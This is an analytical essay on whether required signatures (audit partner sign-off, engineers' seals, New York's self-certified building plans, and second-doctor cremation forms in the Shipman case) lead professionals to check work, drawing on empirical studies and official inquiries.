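Outsiders cannot see how carefully a partner reviewed the audit file, so researchers look for signs of it in the accounts and the audit report. The most common measure is abnormal accruals, which researchers also used to judge the effect of officers' certificates. Cunningham and colleagues predicted each company's accruals from its sales growth, receivables, and property and equipment, using data from other companies in its industry. They calculated how far actual accruals differed from the prediction, subtracted the same difference for a similarly profitable company, and took the absolute value of the result.

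In the main American sample, abnormal accruals averaged about 10% of total assets. The typical company is unlikely to have been manipulating its accounts on that scale, so much of the measure must be ordinary business activity that the model fails to predict. A fall in abnormal accruals might mean that partners challenged more of management's estimates, that managers became more cautious, or that business became more predictable.

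Researchers also count companies that just meet an earnings target. A manager about to miss analysts' forecasts by a cent per share has a strong motive to adjust the accounts to make up the difference, so an unusually high count suggests manipulation. If the count falls after a reform, auditors may have blocked some of these adjustments. But many companies meet their targets honestly, and the count leaves out companies that manipulate their earnings well past the target.

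A qualified opinion, in which the auditor states a reservation about the accounts, is closer to a refusal to sign. Qualified opinions may become more common because partners find more errors, because the accounts have got worse, or because partners want to protect themselves.

Audit fees are a rough guide to effort because extra hours cost money, but higher fees may also compensate partners for greater personal risk. The extra work may also not be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Carcello and Santore (2015) in which named partners gather more evidence and report more cautiously than is optimal.

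A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is much clearer evidence that an auditor missed something. But in the American data, an average of 786 days passed between the start of a misstated period and the announcement of the correction, so Cunningham and colleagues could not use restatements to judge the rule's first year.

### Improvement in Britain but not in the Netherlands

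*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) examined the first year of the British rule. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies just met an earnings threshold. Auditors issued more qualified reports, and reported earnings became more informative to investors. Audit fees also rose. Comparisons with matched companies in the United States and other European countries generally still pointed to better audits in Britain.

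The effect on accruals was large. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate from the British study, based on 2,104 observations, that abnormal accruals fell by 0.041, or about 4% of assets, relative to the comparison companies. This difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change at the comparison companies from the change at the British ones, which removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

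Liu found that after Britain required partners to sign, more analysts followed British companies, and their forecasts became more accurate and closer to one another. He compared these companies, from two years before the rule to two years after it, with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners already had to sign. He attributes the improvement partly to better audits, although forecasts depend less directly on the partner's work than the accounts do.

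In the Netherlands, by contrast, Blay and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change in audit quality after the rule took effect. They compared several measures from before and after the rule, using Britain as the comparison country. A study with too little data can miss a real effect, so they used power tests to estimate how large an effect they would probably have detected. The tests suggested that there was no effect large enough to matter economically.

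### Conflicting results from the United States

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported that audit quality and fees both rose significantly in the first year of the American rule, and that auditors finished their audits sooner. Dao, Xu and Liu (2019), in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, also found that abnormal accruals were lower after the rule and that auditors were more likely to detect material weaknesses, which are serious faults in a company's internal controls.

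Cunningham and colleagues found several similar changes when they compared the same companies before and after the rule. Their accruals data covered 3,185 companies. But most of the apparent improvement disappeared when they added comparison groups.

One group was large companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholder meeting and published the material online. If publicity makes partners more careful, partners who had already been publicly identified should have changed less when Form AP was introduced. The other group was companies whose audit reports were signed between July 2016 and 30 January 2017, just before the rule applied. The table shows the estimated effect of the rule under each approach. For the first three measures, a negative number means an improvement.

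| Measure | Before and after only | Compared with partners already named | Compared with reports signed just before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals, as a share of assets | −0.005* | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Predicted risk of a misstatement (1 = average) | −0.045* | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Apparently wrong opinions on internal controls | 0.015* | 0.017 | −0.019 |
| Audit fees (logarithm) | 0.038* | 0.046* | −0.009 |

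\* Statistically significant at the 10% level or better.

Fees rose by about 4% relative to those at companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to those in the other group. Of the nine aspects of audit quality that Cunningham and colleagues examined, only one improved significantly against the two American groups, which was how soon companies recognised bad news in their earnings relative to good news. Researchers dispute whether the usual test measures this properly. A third comparison, with British companies, showed no significant effect on quality or fees.

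The study doesn't rule out an effect from the rule. In the comparison with partners already named, the 95% confidence interval for accruals ran from −0.019 to 0.014, which includes a fall of 1.9% of assets, and a fall that large would be a worthwhile improvement. But the British estimate of −0.041 is more than twice as large as the biggest fall in that range.

Burke and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues thus disagree mostly about what caused the changes. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier version of the Burke study as comparing the same companies over time, without a separate control group. Their own results give good reason to distrust that design. When they compared the change in the rule's first year with the change in the year before, three of their four main measures showed no significant difference. The changes in audits in 2017 therefore seem to have started before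 firms had to name anyone.

### Why the studies disagree

American accounting firms had argued that their partners were already accountable because investors could sue and the PCAOB inspected their work. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, which covers a period before partners' names were public, gives this some support. After a restatement, partners were replaced at the company that had restated and at their other clients, even though those other clients may not have known of the connection. The firm already knew who had led the failed audit, so publishing the name could add little to its ability to trace the failure to the partner.

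The public may not have added much pressure either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when Form AP filings appeared. Partners have less reason to worry about their public reputation if investors pay little attention to their names.

Stronger litigation and inspection could therefore explain why the American rule had less effect than the British one. Britain does not allow American-style class actions, so its partners may have had more room to become more careful. But this does not explain the Dutch result, since Blay and colleagues chose Britain as a comparison because its legal and accounting environment was similar to that of the Netherlands. The lack of a signature in America does not explain the Dutch result either, because Dutch partners did have to sign.

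The British signature rule was also one of several changes to audit law. According to ICAEW's *Audit-related provisions*, a summary by the chartered accountants' institute, the rule and a new criminal offence for auditors both applied to financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 507*, an auditor who knowingly or recklessly causes an audit report to include something materially misleading can be fined. The offence covers everyone at the firm who is eligible to be the company's auditor, whether or not they signed. Shareholders of listed companies also gained a right to have questions about the audit published. Either change could have made partners more careful. Another provision let auditors agree limits on their liability, which might have had the opposite effect.

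Comparing British companies with foreign ones does not separate the effect of the signature from the effects of these other British reforms. The 2008 financial crisis also complicates the comparison. For companies whose financial year matched the calendar year, the rule first applied in 2009, so a one-year comparison set 2009 against 2008. Accruals can move sharply in a crisis as companies write down assets and customers fail to pay, and the crisis did not necessarily affect foreign companies at the same time or to the same degree.

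Canada offers a better test because its rules applied to different groups of companies at different times. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, studied three of these rules over ten years. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number in the report. Later, Form AP applied to Canadian companies also listed in the United States, and a third rule put the partner's name in the reports of companies without an American listing. Bédard and colleagues could compare Canadian companies under each rule with similar companies it did not yet cover. They could also use restatements, and test whether the Quebec rule had a delayed effect.

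Only three of Bédard and colleagues' 32 main results showed a significant improvement. Chance alone would produce about three significant results at the 10% level, and one or two at the 5% level. They had expected Canada to be a favourable setting for finding an effect because its regulation was less strict than America's. Their result makes the choice of comparison group and the simultaneous reforms more convincing explanations for the British improvement than the signature itself. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Canadian rules disclosed the partner's identity and the study therefore did not test the act of signing.

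American partners may still have become more careful on the riskiest audits. Cunningham and colleagues found that the rule's estimated effect on abnormal accruals was more favourable by 0.07 to 0.09 at companies with material weaknesses, and by about 0.03 at companies facing a higher risk of litigation, than at other companies. The checking condition predicts this pattern, because errors are more likely at companies with material weaknesses and more costly to the auditor where the risk of litigation is higher. But these were a few significant results among dozens of tests, and the other measures of quality did not show the same pattern. Restatements and PCAOB inspection results for the same audits would show more directly whether the partners missed fewer errors.

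## Engineers' seals and New York's self-certified building plans

An engineer who seals a set of drawings should know much more about what they are signing than an audit partner does, because the engineer did or directed the work, while the partner signs an opinion on accounts that the client's staff prepared. The seal is a stamp with the professional's name and licence number, and American states generally require one, with a signature, on the engineering drawings that support a building permit. New York City relies on that signature more heavily than most cities. Since 1995 it has let licensed engineers and architects certify their own plans instead of having a city official examine them, and it has audited some of those plans afterwards. The audits provide an unusually long record of errors in signed work, although the city has changed what it counts several times.

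### What a seal asserts

An engineer who seals a drawing states that they prepared it or were in responsible charge of the people who did, and accepts professional responsibility for it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes a model law for state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the work. Looking through the finished drawings on the day of filing does not meet that standard, because the engineer must take part before the important decisions are made, know whether the people doing the work are competent, and be able to explain how they reached the result.

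Licensing boards and courts mostly apply a negligence standard to sealed designs, asking whether the engineer took the care that a competent engineer would have taken. The seal does not guarantee that the design is free of mistakes.

An engineer who seals work they did not supervise commits an offence, known as plan stamping, even if the drawings are correct. Without this rule, an unlicensed designer could pay a licensed engineer for a stamp, and the public would have no assurance that a qualified person had made the decisions. The rule also gives engineers a reason to stay involved even when errors are rare, because emails, time sheets and payments can show that they had no part in the work. But a board has to look for that evidence, and may have no reason to until something goes wrong.

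As an exception, New York State lets a professional seal documents prepared by someone outside their supervision if the professional reviews the work thoroughly, writes an evaluation of it covering the drawings, calculations and relevant codes, and keeps that evaluation for six years. As with the defence under section 11 of the Securities Act, the signer needs a record of what they checked.

The state that issued the licence holds most of the power to punish. In New York the Board of Regents, which oversees the licensed professions, can censure a professional, fine them up to $10,000 for each charge, or suspend or revoke the licence. People injured by the design can sue. The city can refuse to accept a professional's certification of their own plans, but it can't take away a state licence. The NYC Department of Buildings' *Local Law 108/2019 Notification Regarding Sanctions for False or Non-Compliant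 Professionally-Certified Filings* sets out the grounds for refusal, which include filing plans that the professional should have prepared or supervised but did not, and allowing someone else to misuse their stamp.

### The connection nobody calculated

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. The structural drawings carried the seal of Jack Gillum, the engineer of record.

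In the original design, each steel hanger rod ran unbroken from the ceiling, through a beam of the upper (fourth-floor) walkway, to the lower (second-floor) walkway. A nut under the upper beam supported only the upper walkway. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each rod with two shorter ones that were easier to make and install, one from the ceiling to the upper beam and the other from the upper beam to the lower walkway. The lower walkway then hung from the upper one, so the nut under the upper beam had to support both walkways, twice the original load.

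Gillum's firm reviewed and stamped the fabricator's drawings, which showed the change, without calculating whether the connection could carry the load. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory that investigated the collapse, found that the connection as built had only about 30% of the strength the building code required, and that the original version would have had about 60%. The design was therefore too weak before anyone changed the rods, and a calculation at either stage would have exposed the error.

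The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed connections of this type, but the fabricator had understood that the engineers were responsible for the design. Each firm relied on a check that the other had not made, much as a chief executive may rely on sub-certifications from people who checked nothing. After part of the hotel's atrium roof collapsed during construction in 1979, the engineers reviewed the atrium and gave assurances about its safety, again without calculating the walkway connection.

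In 1985 an administrative judge found Gillum and his project engineer, Daniel Duncan, guilty of gross negligence. Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's authority to practise. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the findings in 1988, rejecting the argument that custom had passed the responsibility to the fabricator.

After the collapse, investigators easily traced the error to the engineer whose seal was on the drawings, and he lost his licence. Both a (the chance of tracing an error to the signer) and L (the signer's loss) were high for an error of this size, yet the threat did not get the work checked. Most likely, the engineers thought there was nothing left to check. Someone who assumes that another firm has designed a connection will estimate that q, the chance of a serious error, is close to zero. One disaster cannot show how often this happens, because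 nobody investigates the thousands of sealed connections that hold.

### A signature in place of an examination

An owner who wants to build in New York ordinarily submits plans to the Department of Buildings, where an examiner looks for breaches of the building code and zoning rules and raises objections. The applicant corrects the plans and resubmits them. Under the self-certification programme, the engineer or architect instead certifies that the plans comply with all applicable laws, and the city issues the permit without a full examination. The department's *Buildings Bulletin 2025-005* (2025), which contains the current rules, gives acceptance under the programme "the same force and effect" as approval after a full examination.

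A seal mainly shows who did the work and who is responsible for it, but a self-certifying architect also states that the result complies with the law.

The city created the programme to clear a backlog of permits, and it grew quickly. Professionals self-certified 20,214 of 57,172 applications, or 35%, in the fiscal year ending June 2001, according to the *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003) by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog. The share reached 45% in fiscal 2010 and 54% by 2015. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings's Audit* (2011) cites a city budget office estimate that ending self-certification would require 69 more staff and cost $7.5 million a year. That is about $276 for each of the 27,166 applications that professionals certified in fiscal 2010.

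City staff still review the zoning of self-certified new buildings, major alterations and enlargements before accepting the plans. The rules also provide for "program audits" of a representative sample of applications after the city has issued the permits, and for targeted audits when a complaint or other evidence suggests a problem. An auditor who finds a defect sends objections to the applicant. If the applicant doesn't resolve them, the city can revoke the permit and stop the work.

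### What the audits found

The program audits use samples, so they include files that nobody has complained about. In fiscal 2001 the Department of Buildings audited a fifth of self-certified applications and found errors in 59% of those audited, excluding Brooklyn, where the data were incomplete. The Comptroller then reviewed a random sample of 73 applications, drawn from each borough in proportion to its filings, and found errors in 49 of them, or 67%. The gap between the two rates may be due to chance, because with a sample of only 73, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 56% to 77%.

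Not all of these errors endangered anyone. City auditors classed 30% of the defective applications, or about 18% of all those they audited, as having serious building-code or zoning problems. The Comptroller's reviewers put 21 of their 73 applications (29%) in that class. One architect had failed to show whether a building had two ways out. Another had not stated on the form that anyone would verify the building's stability. That building may have been stable, but the form was meant to ensure that somebody checked.

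Examiners also disagreed about which errors were serious. A Queens examiner treated an application with no building plans as a serious failure, while a Staten Island examiner called the same omission minor. Examiners in the Bronx and Queens considered errors in fire ratings minor, but those in Staten Island did not. The rate of serious errors therefore depended partly on the borough.

Later figures from the press and the city cover revocation notices, which warn an applicant that the city may cancel a permit. *Self-Certification Crackdown Sparks NY Turf War* (Davis, 2007) reported that the city issued these notices for 41% of the 600 self-certified new-building permits it audited in 2006. The share rose to 51% the next year. It was 20.1% in fiscal 2010, but that figure included all types of work, even minor alterations, which may be easier to get right.

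The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings' Controls* (2016) found problems requiring follow-up in 54 of 79 files that the city had audited (68%), and the Comptroller used this figure as evidence of widespread defects. However, the percentage reflects how the reviewers built the sample, because they chose files by their audit results. They drew 25 at random from the 1,039 that the city's auditors had accepted and 25 from the 747 with problems, then added 29 more that had led to a stop-work order or a ten-day warning of revocation. The 54 files are the last two groups combined.

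A better estimate comes from all 1,786 files the city audited between July 2014 and November 2015, of which 42% had at least one problem. Many of the problems were paperwork errors, such as an unrealistic cost estimate or an unreadable flood map, but one file lacked a detailed plan for keeping tenants safe while the existing stairs were out of use. The Department of Buildings said most of the objections were minor. The Comptroller replied that 30 of the 52 noncompliance notices in the sample were stop-work orders or ten-day warnings. That share has the same selection bias, because the reviewers had sought out files with those outcomes.

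The Comptroller's description implies that about 30 of the 1,786 audits, or 1.7%, led to one of these severe notices. That is hard to reconcile with the city's reports for other years. The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole* gives rates of 29% to 44% for notices threatening revocation in fiscal 2018 to 2021. The Citizens Budget Commission, a group that monitors the city's finances, also put the share of audited jobs with revocations at 30% or more. The city may have counted different notices in different reports, and the 1.7% should be treated with caution.

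| Period | Self-certified | Audited after the permit or approval | What the auditors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001 | 20,214 applications | 20% | Errors in 59% |
| Fiscal 2010 | 27,166 applications | About 11% | Revocation notices for 20.1% |
| July 2014 to November 2015 | 50,685 applications | 10.9% | At least one problem in 42% |
| Fiscal 2022 | 117,753 jobs | 1.6% in the original report, 21.9% in later ones | 5.1% failed |
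| Fiscal 2025 | 104,939 jobs | 23.3% | 2.3% failed |
| July to October 2025 | 36,644 jobs | 23.9% | 2.2% failed |

### Why the recent failure rate is so low

The 59% figure from fiscal 2001 and the recent figure of about 2% are not directly comparable. The earlier figure includes every audited application that contained any error. The recent one includes only applications that failed the audit, not those the auditor accepted conditionally, with minor objections. The group of audited files has also changed.

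The city aimed to audit a random 20% of self-certified applications. It missed that target in fiscal 2010, when it audited 5,543 of the 10,094 selected files, and again in 2014–15, when its audit rate was 10.9%. The first shortfall did not show in the Mayor's Management Report, an annual account of city agencies' performance, which put the fiscal 2010 audit rate at 24.4%. The Comptroller found that this figure also counted zoning reviews and special audits, which were separate from the random sample.

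The same problem may explain why the two figures for fiscal 2022 differ. That year's management report said that the city had audited 1.6% of permit applications for compliance with the construction codes, down from 13.4% three years earlier, according to The Real Deal. The NYC Department of Buildings' report for fiscal 2025 said that 21.9% of self-certified jobs in fiscal 2022 were audited after approval, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of audits. The later report also said that program audits, which use a representative sample, would be on hold until the department added an audit module to DOB NOW, its online filing system. Most of the recent audits were therefore probably not random, and their failure rate is not an estimate for all self-certified plans.

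Software has probably removed some errors too. In the old system, staff had to look through scanned documents for blanks and contradictions. DOB NOW rejects applications that leave certain sections blank and offers only options that fit the type of project. A city spokesperson told The Real Deal that the system automatically catches many of the problems that auditors used to find. Such errors would disappear even if architects checked their plans no more carefully. The remaining errors may be those that software can't detect, such as a false but plausible dimension.

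The NYC Department of Buildings reported a 2.2% failure rate for July to October 2025, the same as in those months a year earlier. These figures predate the full fiscal 2026 report, which the NYC Mayor's Office announced in September in *More Affordable, Safer, Better Run* (2026).

### Whether official examiners did better

Plans that had passed an official examination might have contained as many errors as self-certified plans, so high error rates in self-certified plans do not prove that replacing an examiner with a signature made buildings less safe. A fair test would have the same auditors examine both groups without knowing which was which. All three Comptroller's reports concern audits of self-certified applications, so none provides that comparison.

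The city's 2001 audits of self-certified plans provide some indirect evidence about the examiners, who also carried out those audits. The Comptroller's random sample included 25 applications that the examiners had already audited. They had missed problems in 14 of them, including serious ones in six of those 14. A full examination before the permit might have been more thorough than an audit after it, but many of the same people would have done it. Official review would have caught some of the errors and missed others.

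Ordinary applications also seem to contain many errors when they first arrive. In fiscal 2025 city staff completed 153,551 first reviews in DOB NOW and 106,759 reviews of resubmitted plans, about seven for every ten first reviews. One application can come back several times, and applicants resubmit plans for various reasons, so this ratio is not an error rate, but it suggests that professionals also submit plans that need correcting when they know the city will examine them. If so, self-certified and ordinary plans may differ less in how carefully professionals prepare them than in whether anyone finds the errors before construction starts.

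Comparing self-certified plans with examined ones would not show whether liability makes signers check the work, because applicants choose their route. A careful architect might self-certify a simple job to save time, and a careless one might self-certify a difficult job to avoid questions. Researchers would need to compare similar projects or randomly select which ones are examined.

The audits at least show that a signature did not ensure compliant plans. In 2001 a majority of audited plans contained an error even though a licensed professional had certified that they met every applicable law. Some signers may have checked and missed the error, while others may not have known the rules. The Comptroller suggested requiring professionals to pass a test on the building code before self-certifying, but the Department of Buildings rejected the idea as legally and operationally impractical. Ignorance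 of the code lowers d, the chance that the signer's check will find the error, and a penalty for errors alone cannot make up for that ignorance.

### How likely a careless signer was to be caught

For most defects in building plans, an audit is one of the few ways the signer can be held accountable. A corridor that is slightly too narrow may never hurt anyone, and the building's occupants are unlikely to measure it. The value of a signature therefore depends heavily on how many files the city audits and how thoroughly.

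Suppose that an auditor finds half of the serious errors in a file. The chance that a serious error is caught, a, is then about 10% if 20% of files are audited, about 5.5% at the 10.9% audit rate of 2014–15, and 0.8% at a rate of 1.6%. Suppose also that one application in five has a serious error, roughly as the city's auditors found in 2001, that the signer's own check would cost $300 and find 70% of these errors, and that being caught would cost the signer $50,000 in lost business. Checking is then worthwhile if a exceeds about 4.3%, which it does at the first two audit rates but not at the third. The $300 and $50,000 are invented, but the example shows how leaving an audit post unfilled can weaken a penalty even when the law stays the same.

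Audit rates also varied widely between signers. In fiscal 2001, one Manhattan applicant filed 378 self-certified applications and had 13 audited (3.4%), while a Brooklyn applicant filed 107 and had one audited. A professional who submitted more than 15% of the Bronx's self-certified applications was never audited, but a Staten Island applicant had 72 of 84 applications audited. Most borough offices kept no record of why they chose particular files, so these differences may not reflect a sensible focus on people with a bad record. A professional who filed often could learn from experience that their applications were rarely audited.

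By 2003 a central unit was choosing every fifth application from a computer list, which should have evened out the risk of being chosen. But in 2016 the city replaced the 20% requirement with a "representative" sample of no fixed size, before it had finished working out which projects were riskiest.

Late audits weakened the threat further. In the Comptroller's sample of 50 audits from fiscal 2010, 12 started late, one of them 157 days after the deadline. By the time a late audit finds a mistake, the contractor may have already built it, which makes it more expensive to correct. The owner is likely to bear much of that cost unless the architect can be made to repay it.

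### What a signer could lose

An audit finding does not usually lead to a penalty. Under the current rules, the applicant meets with the auditor and corrects the plans, and the city revokes the permit only if the objections remain unresolved. A professional could therefore file plans without checking them and, if the city audits them, fix whatever the auditor finds.

Discipline was much rarer than serious errors. In fiscal 2001 the city disciplined 21 professionals over self-certification, including 16 who lost the right to self-certify, while its auditors found serious problems in 638 applications. The ratio of about 30 to one is only a rough guide, because one professional could have filed many of those applications and some of the disciplinary cases began earlier. From the start of the programme until early 2003, 23 people lost the right to self-certify. In 2022 at least 23 gave it up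 voluntarily after the city accused them of breaking the rules.

Losing the privilege is also a limited punishment, because the architect can still practise and submit plans for ordinary examination. In fiscal 2025 applications took an average of 20 days from filing to approval, partly because applicants spent time making corrections. An owner in a hurry may prefer an architect who can avoid that delay. The loss could therefore be severe for someone whose business depends on quick permits, but it would be minor for a professional who rarely self-certifies.

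The case of Robert Scarano, a prolific Brooklyn architect, showed how separate the city's penalties were from the state's. Davis reports that city audits in 2006 found reckless or misleading plans for more than 30 of his properties. Some plans labelled entire habitable floors as mezzanines to get around height limits. A construction worker had died in a collapse at one of his self-certified projects. Scarano agreed to leave the self-certification programme, and in return the city promised not to refer the case to the state agency that licenses architects. The city's buildings commissioner defended the deal as the quickest way to stop him from certifying plans, and said the state already knew about the case and could act on its own. In 2010, the city barred Scarano from filing any plans after an administrative judge found that he had made false statements about other buildings.

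A 2007 state law let the city reject self-certified plans from professionals with a record of breaking the code. State education officials, who oversee professional licences, objected that this created a second disciplinary system with its own standard of proof. The president of the state's architects' association worried that the city would not be able to tell deliberate evasion from honest mistakes, since even the best drawings contain discrepancies.

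Local Law 108 of 2019 requires the city to notify the state within ten business days of any sanction, including one agreed in a settlement, so a private promise like the one in Scarano's case would no longer be possible. The NYC Department of Buildings must also send professionals an annual notice of the penalties they face. After a hearing, the city must exclude, suspend or restrict anyone who knowingly or negligently certifies plans that are false or do not comply with the law. It must do the same to anyone who, within 12 months, submits two self-certified applications with errors that lead to the revocation of a permit or show incompetence. An excluded professional can apply to return after a year but must then serve at least six months' probation. Anyone who makes a false or noncompliant certification during probation permanently loses the privilege.

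The negligence standard gives these rules an advantage over the officers' certificates under Sarbanes–Oxley, because ignorance of an error is no defence for a professional who should have found it. The law also makes sanctions mandatory, which should make L more predictable, but it does much less to raise a. Officials cannot punish a defect that no auditor has seen, and while program audits are on hold, a signer whose plans attract no complaint faces little risk of being randomly selected for audit.

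### The column at Billingsley Terrace

On 11 December 2023 a corner of a seven-storey apartment building at 1915 Billingsley Terrace in the Bronx collapsed. Nobody died, but more than 150 people lost their homes. An engineer hired by the owner to plan façade repairs had mistaken a load-bearing column for a decorative one, and the corner collapsed while workers were repairing the column.

The engineer had self-certified the plans. At a City Council hearing the following March, officials said that a full examination would not have caught the mistake, according to citymeetings.nyc's transcript, *DOB's processes for auditing professionally certified plans*. Examiners look mainly at zoning, exits and other aspects of life safety. They do not usually check whether a column is structural, which one official traced to the city's financial troubles in the 1970s. The buildings commissioner, James Oddo,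 said that someone would have had to stand at the site and compare the drawings with the building to find the error.

The department had an interest in clearing its programme of blame, but its explanation is consistent with what its auditors were supposed to examine. The official list for program audits in 2010 and 2015 covered zoning, fire protection, exits, access for disabled people and fees, but not structural strength. The professional's own care was therefore the main safeguard against most structural errors, whether or not the city examined the plans. Self-certification removed an official check on zoning and fire exits, but it did not remove a structural check at Billingsley Terrace because the city did not make one.

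The engineer settled with the city in 2024, agreeing to pay $10,000 and to stop inspecting façades for two years. The settlement did not affect his state licence. The collapse made the error easy to trace, as at the Hyatt Regency, so a was close to 1. But a $10,000 fine is a weak incentive. If a is 1 and a $300 check has a 70% chance of finding the error, the fine alone justifies the check only if more than about 4% of jobs contain such an error. Engineers presumably mistake load-bearing columns for decoration much less often than that. Lawsuits, lost work and the suspension add to L, and most engineers do not want to endanger people, whatever the penalty. Still, the city's fine was far too small to reflect the harm such an error can do if missed.

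In June 2025 the city narrowed the programme. From 1 July, professionals could no longer self-certify plans for supporting excavations or for underpinning, which strengthens the foundations of existing buildings. Mistakes in this work can damage the building next door, whose owner did not choose the engineer. The city did not exclude façade repairs. The building code requires an independent engineer to review the structural design of some of the city's largest buildings, but repairs to a seven-storey apartment house fall well below that threshold.

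## The second doctor's signature

For more than a century, England required a second doctor's signature for most cremations. This was a countersignature, which confirms what someone else has already signed. The second doctor earned a fee and had to state in writing what they had done to check, yet Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP), repeatedly obtained these signatures for patients he had murdered. American hospitals also use countersignatures every day on notes, charts and orders, but there is much less evidence about what those signatures achieve.

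### Three doctors for each cremation

If suspicion arises after a burial, the authorities can dig up the body, but a cremation destroys the evidence. Regulations of 1903 therefore added checks for cremations. The Shipman Inquiry's *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners* (2003) found that those checks had barely changed in a hundred years. Unless a coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths, had taken over the case, three doctors usually took part:

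1. The doctor who had treated the patient completed Form B, which gave the cause of death, the time the doctor last saw the patient alive and the names of anyone present at the death.
2. A second doctor made a "personal inquiry" and confirmed the cause of death on Form C. This doctor needed at least five years' registration and could not be a relative or partner of the first.
3. A medical referee, a doctor who worked part-time for the crematorium, examined the forms and authorised the cremation. The referee had to be satisfied that the cause of death was "definitely ascertained", and could order a post-mortem examination or refuse permission.

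In 2003 the recommended fees were £45.50 for each of the two forms and £5.50 for the referee, paid from the dead person's estate.

On Form C, the second doctor answered whether he or she had seen the body, carefully examined the outside of it, carried out a post-mortem and questioned the doctor who had completed Form B. Questions 5 to 8 covered whether the second doctor had questioned anyone else, such as another doctor, a nurse, a person present at the death or a relative. The regulations did not require a "yes" to any question. On their own forms, the crematoria required the second doctor to see the body, examine it and talk to the treating doctor, but most did not require the second doctor to talk to anyone else.

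Under the Cremation Act 1902, a person who wilfully signed a false certificate to obtain a cremation could go to prison for up to two years. In effect, signers were liable only if they knew the certificate was false, so the law gave a second doctor who trusted a colleague little reason to look for lies.

### How Shipman obtained the signatures

Shipman killed at least 215 patients over 24 years, most of them while he worked in Hyde, near Manchester. He usually certified a natural cause of death himself, which kept the coroner from investigating. If the family chose cremation, he also needed a colleague's signature.

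Shipman would call on the second doctor and give a long, persuasive account of the patient's illness and death. These doctors didn't ask for the medical records, and they often saw Form B only later, at the funeral director's premises, after they had accepted Shipman's account. Some signed without noticing that Form B contradicted itself, and most gave the body only a cursory look. Even a careful examination would not have exposed him, because it could have shown at most an injection mark, which is unremarkable on a sick patient.

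The treating doctor usually chose the second doctor, and pairs of practices often signed each other's forms. From 1993 Shipman took nearly all of his forms to the Brooke Practice, and three of its doctors brought their forms to him. The Shipman Inquiry observed that if a second doctor studied the medical history minutely, the treating doctor might take the next form to a less conscientious colleague.

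Asking for the records could also offend, because it implied that the treating doctor might be wrong or dishonest. At one hospice, staff routinely left the records out for the second doctor, so reading them did not suggest any distrust.

Few doctors understood that Form C was supposed to catch wrongdoing. Those who gave evidence admitted they had never thought of themselves as "policing" their colleagues. At most, they looked for honest mistakes in the diagnosis.

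Official opinion had encouraged this attitude. In 1971 a government committee under Norman Brodrick judged the risk of secret homicide negligible and recommended abolishing Form C, which it considered valueless. The British Medical Association resisted abolition. In 1960 one of its officials had claimed that an independent doctor questioned relatives, nurses and others in every case, and that knowing this deterred criminals. In fact, many of the association's members questioned nobody.

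The second doctors believed that serious errors were very rare (a low q in the checking condition), and they were badly wrong about Shipman's forms. But their check also had almost no chance of finding an error (a low d), because they had only Shipman's own account and a body with no revealing signs. A heavier penalty could have helped only if it had led doctors to check information that Shipman did not control.

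### What the referees added

Two medical referees at Dukinfield crematorium, Betty Hinchliffe and Jane Holme, authorised the cremation of 207 of Shipman's patients, 130 of whom he had killed. Both had spent nearly all their careers in child health and had little experience of elderly patients or of cremation forms. Neither had ever ordered a post-mortem or referred a death to the coroner.

Holme told the inquiry that she made a clerical check to ensure that the forms were complete. Hinchliffe said that she assembled the information like "a little jigsaw puzzle", but the inquiry did not believe her, partly because she had let through forms containing inconsistent information. Referees received no training, and many elsewhere also saw the job as clerical.

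A referee who wanted to investigate faced strong pressure not to. The forms typically arrived the day before the funeral, after two doctors had agreed on the cause of death. Ordering a post-mortem meant postponing the ceremony and sometimes charging the family for the examination. The family could also avoid the post-mortem by choosing burial or another crematorium.

The inquiry cited a rare measurement of what referees caught. James (1995) examined 250 copies of Form B from one cremation authority and found errors in the cause of death on 10% of them. A second doctor and a referee had passed these forms, about 25 in all, without a post-mortem, a referral to the coroner or even a query to the doctor who had filled in the form. However, the sample came from a single authority, and an incorrect cause of death is rarely a sign of murder.

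### One question to somebody else

Some crematoria required a "yes" to at least one of questions 5 to 8. The inquiry learned this in July 2002 from Derek North, a GP in Hampshire, who was amazed that doctors elsewhere answered "no" to all four. Home Office officials, who were responsible for the system, had not known about the requirement either.

The requirement to speak to someone other than the treating doctor usually appeared as a short note on the form, and it changed what doctors did. Where it applied, they complied in all but a few cases, while elsewhere most spoke only to the treating doctor. Some said that questioning a bereaved family would be cruel, but doctors who did it routinely reported no hostility or distress, as long as the family expected the call. Many thought that relatives valued the chance to raise concerns.

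In Hyde, such a call would often have contradicted Shipman. He wrote on Form B that the warden of Maureen Ward's sheltered housing had been present when she died. The warden would have replied that she was not there, and that she had seen Ward out that day, apparently well. Shipman also falsely named Joyce Woodhead's sister as present at her death. When Eileen Crompton died in a residential home, the deputy manager had heard Shipman say that the injection he was about to give would "kill or cure". Shipman could risk lying on Form B because it was confidential and the families never saw it.

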